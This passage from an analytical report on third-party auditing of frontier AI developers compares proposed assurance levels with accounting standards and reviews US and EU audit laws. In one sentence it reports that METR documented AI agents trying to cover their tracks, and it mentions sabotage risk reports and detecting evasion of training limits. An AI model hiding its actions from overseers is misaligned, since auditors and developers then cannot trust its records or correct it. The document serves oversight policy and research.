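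In the AAL-4 example, hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company has kept to agreed limits on retraining models for dangerous capabilities, "even accounting for potential evasion attempts". Auditors at this level could detect even fairly small hidden training runs. They could still miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in a well-studied cryptographic algorithm.

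The rules on independence also tighten at each level. An AAL-1 auditor need only make standard disclosures about conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, auditors should be accredited, earn their income from a range of clients and wait before moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay them, and an oversight body must be able to inspect the audit. AAL-4 would probably require government involvement and security clearances.

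Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest, for example, that a company might count as leading if it has produced a system in the past year that was within three months of the state of the art.

### Costs and dates against events

Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The figures for the lower levels may be too low for auditors who use AI to analyse evidence. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days, enough to pay for an entire AAL-1 audit by these estimates. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large developer, though, since Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its evaluation work with Accenture.

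The forecast date for AAL-2 was too early. In September 2026, after the forecast period had ended, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* still described most third-party evaluations as pre-release tests through external interfaces, which is roughly the access an AAL-1 auditor has. Deeper access began in the autumn with METR's 11-week study of AI acceleration at Anthropic. According to the announcement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's assessors may receive source code and versions of a model saved during training, depending on what each assessment needs.

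This is the kind of access AAL-2 requires, but neither project is a completed AAL-2 audit. METR measured the speed of Anthropic's research rather than checking its safety practices, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI are not over. AAL-2 also requires accredited auditors, and in January Brundage and colleagues were only recommending an accreditation programme.

AAL-3 looks unlikely to be ready in early 2027, and even if it were, an engagement lasting several years could only begin then. METR's desks at Anthropic are a step towards AAL-3, but METR can't see the design of the models. OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo may interview, whereas an AAL-3 auditor could speak to anyone relevant. GovAI recommends that assessments inside companies become continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter, which would bring them closer to AAL-3.

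In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible with existing technology. It may depend on methods that let auditors test a model without the auditors or the company revealing their secrets to each other. Anthropic and UK AISI had tried one such method, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Late 2027 is therefore an ambitious date for AAL-4.

### AAL-1, AAL-2 and the accountants' levels

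AAL-1 has the same name as the accountants' limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with reasonable assurance. Neither match is exact.

An AAL-1 audit could fall short of limited assurance under ISAE 3000 in several ways. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and may continue after only disclosing a conflict of interest, and the IAASB would accept neither practice. The audit may also lack suitable criteria. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use predefined criteria but acknowledge that there is no agreed set detailed enough for frontier AI.

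As they concede, some other fields, such as accounting, would not call AAL-1 work an audit.

AAL-2 differs from reasonable assurance mainly in how it treats deception. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, whereas a financial auditor must seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material error, whether from a mistake or from fraud. The difference may be small in practice, because accountants are allowed to accept documents as genuine unless they have a reason for doubt, and Brundage and colleagues note that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

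METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report shows that real audits can be hard to place on the scale. Brundage and colleagues class the review as one of the first AAL-1 audits, but it was partly below that level and partly above it. Its length and its reliance on Anthropic's own statements fit AAL-1. However, an AAL-1 auditor is also supposed to run its own tests, and METR mainly examined Anthropic's evidence and reasoning. METR also saw the full report without redactions, which is the kind of access that Brundage and colleagues list under AAL-2.

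An accountant could not have issued METR's review as limited assurance, for two reasons. The criteria were unsuitable because "very low" risk was not defined. METR also said that it agreed with Anthropic about the risk, and accountants make positive statements of that kind only when they give reasonable assurance.

Web searches in December 2026 found no engagement from that year in which the evaluator declared an AAL, though they could have missed a report that mentions one. METR's November study of Anthropic came closest, but METR expressed its confidence in ordinary words.

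### What the audit report must state

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level and several other items. For an AAL-2 audit of claim B, the entries might look like this.

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions | Releases to customers from January to December. We excluded models that only staff used, because the company refused access. |
| Assurance level | AAL-2 |
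| Conclusion and reservations | 39 of the 40 releases passed the check. We could not establish whether the May release did. |
| Reasoning | We compared all 40 signed forms with the server logs and repeated the tests recorded in 10 of the files. |
| Assumptions and conditions | We assumed that nobody had falsified the logs. The conclusion applies to the version of the release check in force in December. |
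| Recommendations | The company should block any release that lacks a signed form. |
| Documentation | Our notes on each file, without confidential passages |

The entry on assumptions is especially useful because readers can see from it what would have to be false for the conclusion to fail. But the list has no entry for criteria, which the IAASB requires assurance reports to identify, and readers can't tell what "passed" means without the text of the release check.

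The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a standardised summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. If the company writes the summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair. An arbitrator, or eventually a standards body, would settle disputes over redactions.

Brundage and colleagues also say that an auditor should draw "adverse inferences" if a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite accounting standards as precedent. But under those standards, missing evidence alone can't justify an adverse conclusion. In the example above, an accountant could report that the company had refused access to its internal models, but could not conclude from the refusal alone that those models had not gone through the check.

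### Common Criteria and the misreading of levels

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software, has had a similar scale since the 1990s, with seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1, evaluators mostly test whether a product works as its maker describes. At EAL4, they also study its design and source code. At EAL7, the maker must verify the design with formal mathematics.

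The Common Criteria's Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) grade the depth of scrutiny, but buyers often read them as grades of security. The maker states what its product should protect against, and evaluators check the product against that statement, so a maker that claims little can still earn a fairly high level. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate against requirements that assumed well-managed systems and users who were not hostile, and that did not call for protection from determined attackers.

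Higher levels involve tests against more skilled attackers, so they are somewhat related to security. But the US scheme stopped using the levels for new evaluations and now tests products against detailed requirements for each product type.

The AALs are open to the same misreading. A company could advertise an "AAL-3 audit" and say little about the result. Brundage and colleagues partly address this problem, because their auditors would assess a company against laws and industry practice as well as its own claims. But companies could still leave out the auditors' conclusion unless they had to publish it wherever they mentioned the level.

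Combining the evaluator's access and the system's quality in a single rating causes a different confusion. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes four ratings. A 1, the lowest, means that the evaluator had inadequate access, and a 2 means that access was adequate but the system fell short of basic industry expectations. The overall rating is the rating of the worst-rated stage in the system's life. If a careful developer withholds its training data while a careless one shows the evaluator everything, the careful developer gets a 1 and the careless one gets a 2, even if the careful developer's system is much safer. An auditor using the AALs would state the level and the conclusion separately.

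### The dispute over a new scale

Some specialists think that AI does not need its own scale. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that ISAE 3000 already covers independence, evidence and the form of the conclusion. Brown lists "opinion tiering" among what AI specialists should not rebuild from scratch, and a new set of assurance levels would be an example. Brown thinks the main gap is the lack of suitable criteria.

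Brown's best evidence comes from the EU's compulsory audits of large online platforms. The European Commission drew on ISAE 3000 for these audits and required reasonable assurance. The accounting firms could answer procedural questions, such as whether a platform had followed its own policies, but they struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because there were few criteria for judging this.

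*A framework for assurance audits of algorithmic systems* (2024), by Lam, Lange, Brown and colleagues, had made a similar proposal. It modelled its "criterion audit" on financial auditing and showed how to derive criteria for New York City's bias audits of hiring software.

Part of the case for a new scale is the risk of deception. Reasonable and limited assurance differ in how much work the evaluator does, but readers cannot tell from either label whether the evaluator was prepared for a company that forges its records. A government checking a rival country's compliance with a treaty would need to know this. An honest developer could also supply false records unknowingly, since METR documented AI agents that tried to cover their tracks in its pilot with four companies.

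The other part of the case is how quickly AI systems change. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that they are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues want a conclusion to lapse, or its assurance level to fall, when something important changes. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, investigate events such as a major release when they occur, and use software to watch for daily changes. If a developer altered its filter, the conclusion on claim A would be flagged until someone rechecked it. An ordinary assurance report, by contrast, is dated but stays on the company's website unchanged.

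These are real needs, but they don't necessarily require new levels. ISAE 3000 lets evaluators choose their procedures, so they could test for forged records or repeat their work after every release. The IAASB rejected more detailed labels because nobody could say precisely how much confidence each one represented, and the AALs have the same problem. Brundage and colleagues define the levels largely by time, access and methods, but two auditors with the same access could do work of very different quality.

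Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as preliminary sketches and suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage adds that the proposal is only a vision and that real auditing standards need much more detail. Both sides have an interest in how the field develops. Brundage co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, and its donors include AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents. Brown's organisation, BABL AI, trains AI auditors.

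Brundage and colleagues disagree with Brown less than it first appears. Brundage and colleagues accept that agreed criteria are missing. Brown accepts that accountants need guidance on sampling and materiality for systems whose answers vary from one run to the next, and that few people have both auditing and AI skills. ISAE 3000 is the better starting point for narrow claims such as A and B, because its rules on evidence and independence are much more detailed than those for AAL-1 or AAL-2. The new scale adds most at AAL-3 and AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide. In the meantime, evaluators could state in every report what they assumed about the developer's honesty, which is the scale's most useful feature and doesn't require using the levels.

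## What laws and public commitments require evaluators to conclude

Developers invited most of the evaluations so far. Laws and public commitments now call for outside evaluation too, but few require the evaluator to conclude whether a safety claim is true. Illinois requires both an audit and a conclusion but doesn't set a level of assurance. The EU's Digital Services Act is the only law in the table that sets a level, and it applies to online platforms.

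| Instrument | Does it require outside evaluation? | Subject | Must the evaluator conclude? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No; developers disclose how far outsiders took part | Catastrophic risk | No | None |
| California AB 1405 | No; it regulates auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | Yes, if an audit takes place | None |
| California SB 813 | No; it creates a class of approved auditors | Risks of AI systems | No | None |
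| New York RAISE Act | No | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks | Yes | None stated |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | It would | Mitigation of catastrophic risk | Apparently | None in the published summaries |
| White House accord | Promised, with no legal force | Whether controls work as intended | Implied | None |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Yes for companies that sign, with two exceptions | Model testing | No | None |
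| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, every year | Platforms' legal obligations | Yes | Reasonable assurance |

### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The audit rules cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less computing is not a "frontier model" under the Act, however capable it is.

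From 2028, such a company must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, and must comply with it. It must also hire an independent auditor every year. According to the enacted text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit report must include:

- whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the section on frameworks;
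- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the method of the audit and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the people who took part and any conflicts of interest;
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The first item requires a conclusion, so a list of findings from agreed-upon procedures would not be enough. But the section does not specify a level of assurance. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" for their rules on auditing company accounts, which require reasonable assurance, so a court might read that level into the Act. A testing laboratory that has never used those rules might read the phrase more loosely. Until the required level is clarified,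 one auditor could report substantial compliance after months of testing and another after a few interviews, and readers could tell the difference only by comparing their descriptions of method.

Claim B, that all 40 releases passed the written release check, would probably fall within an Illinois audit. The framework has to cover how the developer reviews risk assessments before it deploys a model, and a release check is an obvious way to review them. But the word "substantially" leaves room for exceptions. If 39 releases passed and one did not, claim B would be false, but the auditor could still conclude that the developer had substantially complied, and would have to describe the exception only if it was material.

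The audit may cover Claim A, that a filter lets through fewer than 1 in 100 prohibited requests, under a different provision. The section on frameworks also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks compliance with the whole section. If the filter is meant to stop people getting help with biological weapons, and the auditor finds that it lets through 5 in 100 prohibited requests, the developer's public claim could be a breach. Statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time are exempt, so the auditor would have to judge what the developer knew as well as how the filter performed.

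The Act limits the audit to compliance with its section on frameworks, although the law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the Act generally. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in a different section, so an auditor could give a favourable conclusion about a developer that had failed to report one.

The weakest part of the scheme is that the developer writes most of the criteria. A company that promises "appropriate" testing will find it easier to comply than one that promises 20 named tests, and Stelling and colleagues found that vague promises were already common. The Act requires each framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't specify how strict the thresholds should be. If a developer weakens its framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.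 The auditor would then check compliance with the weaker version.

### Access and publication in Illinois

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Most evaluators in 2026 were in a weaker position because they depended on what each developer agreed to show them. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Strict limits on notes could make it hard for accountants to keep the file their standards require.

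Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. State officials also receive the redacted copy. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. However, the Act exempts any full reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators may have expected officials to obtain some.

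The section gives the auditor no way to challenge a redaction. The Illinois developer must describe and justify its redactions, but it has little reason to mention that a redacted paragraph contained the main evidence for one of the auditor's reservations. Apollo has more protection under its private agreement with OpenAI, which allows it to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to DLA Piper. These are small sums for companies with revenue above $500 million. The larger risk for a developer may be how others use the report. Cooley warns that it could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. A developer that follows this advice may share less with its auditor than legislators hoped.

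### Who could carry out the Illinois audits?

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the Act relies on a profession that does not yet exist. It requires auditors to be competent and experienced and to have experts in frontier model safety, but there is no licence, registry or disciplinary board for them. Accounting firms know how to audit compliance but lack the technical knowledge, while specialist laboratories have that knowledge but mostly test models. Both men co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from a new profession, but their description of the gap is accurate.

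The Act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. It seems to allow a research partnership with no money at stake, so the suggestion that it rules out laboratories that have research relationships with developers goes too far. Unless the reference to auditing standards brings in accountants' own independence rules, the Act also seems to let a developer hire an auditor who helped write the framework, which accountants would treat as a self-review threat.

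Illinois legislators had other audit proposals before them, including HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. As introduced by Representative Daniel Didech, the bill also provided for third-party audits of large frontier developers, and it would have extended safety plans to large chatbot providers. Pritzker signed SB 315.

### California: rules for auditors and no duty to hire one

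California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley.

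On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and regulates any "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of an AI system or model's controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law". The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires each report to contain six things.

| Required content | Type of output |
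|---|---|
| The scope and objectives | Background |
| The results, with documents that show the basis for them | Findings or conclusions |
| Measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, if appropriate | Recommendations |
| Whether the company adopted and followed the internal safety standards within the scope | Conclusion |
| Limitations, including matters not assessed and material gaps in evidence or access | Scope limitations |
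| A signed statement that the audit complied with the law | The auditor's statement about its own work |

The list does not include a level of assurance. The fourth item does require the auditor to answer a question much like claim B. The fifth is a strength because, if a developer refused to show 10 of its 40 release files, the auditor would have to report the gap. The Illinois Act has no such explicit requirement, although a careful auditor could mention the gap when describing its method.

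A licensed accountant's report can instead satisfy AB 1405 by addressing the required subjects and complying with professional standards, including the AICPA's attestation standards. Those standards cover examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures, and AB 1405 does not specify which type of engagement is required. An accountant who performed an examination would state that it gave reasonable assurance, while a registered auditor from another profession could omit the level of assurance. A customer comparing two developers might therefore find a stated level in only one of the reports.

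The definition of a covered audit is also narrow. An audit of whether a developer complies with SB 53 would qualify. A laboratory that sends a model prohibited requests to test claim A probably would not need to register, because it is measuring the model's behaviour rather than the controls that a state law requires. If so, the registration rules would leave out most of the outside testing that developers commission today.

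### Approved verifiers and the effect on lawsuits

SB 813, the other law that Newsom signed, creates a voluntary higher tier. A state agency will designate auditors as independent verification organizations if they show expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations may charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the result. Each must report every year on its methods, governance and funding, but does not have to report what it found at any company.

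Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organization or undergo a covered audit. Developers do have one incentive, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The wording refers to the fact of the audit and not to its result, so a company could try to gain credit from an audit that went badly. The other side could use the same report to show that the company knew about the problem.

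Illinois requires audits but does not register auditors. Audits will remain voluntary under California's law, although the state will register auditors. An audit done for Illinois would count as a covered audit in California only if it also examined compliance with California law.

On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brings forward the work on both laws. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the state must publish the criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in January 2029. In the order, Newsom also asked experts whether the law should place auditors inside AI companies and require outside verification of safety frameworks and risk assessments. CBS News' *Newsom order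 forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order does not require a shutdown mechanism.

On 18 November, the experts recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also want the state to license auditors and to consider assigning evaluations itself, so that companies no longer choose their evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

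State assignment would address that pressure directly. There is some reason to expect it would make reports more honest, based on the Gujarat trial, in which researchers randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories. But baseline standards may affect the conclusions more, because they would replace criteria that each developer writes for itself. The recommendations have no force until legislators act on them, and the next session opens on 7 December.

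### The White House accord

The signatories of the one-page accord of 29 September 2026 promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and a committee of independent directors. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

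The wording implies a conclusion, because an evaluator who assesses *whether* controls work would normally give an answer. But the answer depends on what the company intended. If a developer designs its filter to stop 95 in 100 prohibited requests, and it does, an evaluator could accurately report that the filter operates as intended. Claim A would still be false, because 5 in 100 prohibited requests get through. A SOC 2 report has much the same limitation.

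National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no test methods, reporting requirements or duty to publish. Evaluators' reports go to the directors' committee, so the public may have only the company's word for what an evaluator concluded. The accord also has no legal weight, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

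Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed in December that each must hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. This order is awkward because the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor would presumably use as criteria. The companies also aim to convene the directors' committee by the end of January, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so the directors may meet before they have an auditor's report.

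A company can interpret the promise loosely. Under OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors, for example, only some of the work examines controls.

### The FRONTIER Act bill

The accord's signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify" their promises. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would go further than the accord. It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

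The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which campaigns for this model of regulation, explains that the government would license competing verification organizations and could revoke the license of any whose work proved unreliable. Developers and verifiers would be held to the same standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". CBS News reports that OpenAI supports the audits (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

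This conclusion would be much harder to reach than the one in Illinois. An Illinois auditor has to establish whether a company did what its framework promised, whereas a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to decide whether those measures were adequate, which is closer to METR's judgements on Anthropic's risk reports. Neither the summary that Ripon Advance reports nor Fathom's statement mentions a level of assurance. Fathom sees the lack of a fixed test method as an advantage because verifiers could improve their methods as the technology changes. That is reasonable for methods, but competing verifiers would also need to agree on what "adequate" means. Otherwise, a developer could obtain a favourable conclusion by hiring the verifier with the lowest standard.

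The threat of losing a licence would discourage leniency only where a failure becomes visible. A verifier that is lenient about catastrophic risks might have a clean record for years because nothing had yet gone wrong.

If Congress passed the bill, it could also change how developers comply in Illinois. The state's Act lets officials designate a federal law whose audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the Act's, and a developer could then comply with the federal law instead.

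### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to test its model and to have qualified, independent outsiders test it too.

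A developer may do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, another model that has already been through the code's process. The second is when the developer searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

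The second exception is understandable in a field with few evaluators, but it could reward a developer for offering poor terms. If a company offers evaluators little access and no freedom to publish, good ones may turn it down, and the company can then report that it found nobody suitable.

Even when outsiders take part, the code does not require them to conclude anything about the overall risk. They contribute test results, and the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer then sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, with any available reports from the outsiders or its reasons for not using outsiders. For claim A, an evaluator could meet the code's expectations by reporting that 7 of 1,000 prohibited requests got through and leaving the developer to interpret the result.

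### The Digital Services Act: compulsory reasonable assurance

The EU's rules for online platforms are stricter. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its legal obligations, which range from publishing clear terms of service to assessing and reducing the risks its service creates for society.

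A further regulation, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, requires the auditor to reach its conclusions with reasonable assurance. There are three possible opinions:

- "positive", if the platform complied;
- "positive with comments", if it complied but the auditor recommends improvements;
- "negative", if it did not comply.

If the auditor can't examine part of the subject or can't reach an opinion on it, the report must explain why. The law therefore allows something like an accountant's disclaimer, although a disclaimer is not one of the three opinions.

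The middle category is questionable because it combines the conclusion and the recommendations in one label, while accountants keep them separate. A platform that received a trivial suggestion and a platform that only just complied could both be placed in this category.

The overall opinion can mislead in the other direction, because a negative conclusion on one obligation makes the opinion on the whole platform negative. Suppose a platform has 50 obligations and a 98 percent chance of complying with each, independently of the others. The chance that it complies with all of them is

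0.98^50 ≈ 0.36, or about 36 percent.

Nearly two-thirds of such platforms would receive a negative overall opinion, and so would a platform that broke half the rules, so readers need the separate conclusions to tell them apart.

A platform that receives anything other than a positive opinion has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. The European Commission receives the full audit report, but the platform may remove confidential information from the public version. The platform chooses and pays its auditor, but the auditor must not have provided other services on the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, must not serve the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and must not accept fees that depend on the result.

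Brown found that accounting firms managed the procedural questions in these audits but struggled with algorithms because they lacked criteria for judging them. This problem is worst for the duty to reduce risks to society. The law requires measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and an auditor has to give a high-confidence opinion on whether the measures meet that standard, even though two competent auditors could disagree about all three terms.

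### From platforms to AI developers

The platform audits are good evidence that a legislature can require a level of assurance for claims such as B. Whether a company followed its release check is the kind of question accounting firms have answered for platforms. Illinois could add the words "reasonable assurance" to its Act without inventing a new type of audit, and readers would then know that every favourable conclusion was based on at least an examination.

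Requiring reasonable assurance would not help much with a conclusion about "adequate mitigation", because a legal requirement for high confidence doesn't supply the criteria that high confidence depends on. If the FRONTIER Act required reasonable assurance, an honest verifier might have to decline to reach a conclusion on the most serious risks, and a less careful one might adopt the developer's own definition of "adequate". Legislators could avoid this by asking for reasonable assurance on whether the developer followed its procedures and, separately, an expert judgement, labelled as such, on whether those procedures are good enough.

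Platforms are also easier to audit in one important way, because they make millions of similar decisions about posts and advertisements, and an auditor can sample past decisions to estimate an error rate. An AI developer might release 40 models in a year, each different from the last, and there are no past cases of the catastrophe that its framework is meant to prevent.

The Commission can read the full audit report, so officials can check whether a redaction hides something important. It can also open its own investigation and fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, a thousand times the highest Illinois penalty. A platform therefore risks more by ignoring a negative opinion.

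Timing is another reason annual audits suit platforms better. A platform that learns in November that its complaint system has been failing can repair it and reconsider the complaints. But if an Illinois auditor finds in November that a developer skipped a model's release check in January, customers will have been using the model for ten months, and anyone who downloaded its weights will still have them. A yearly conclusion on claim B can deter a developer from skipping the next check. To stop an unsafe release, a law would need to require an outside conclusion before the model goes out, which neither the Illinois Act nor the accord does.
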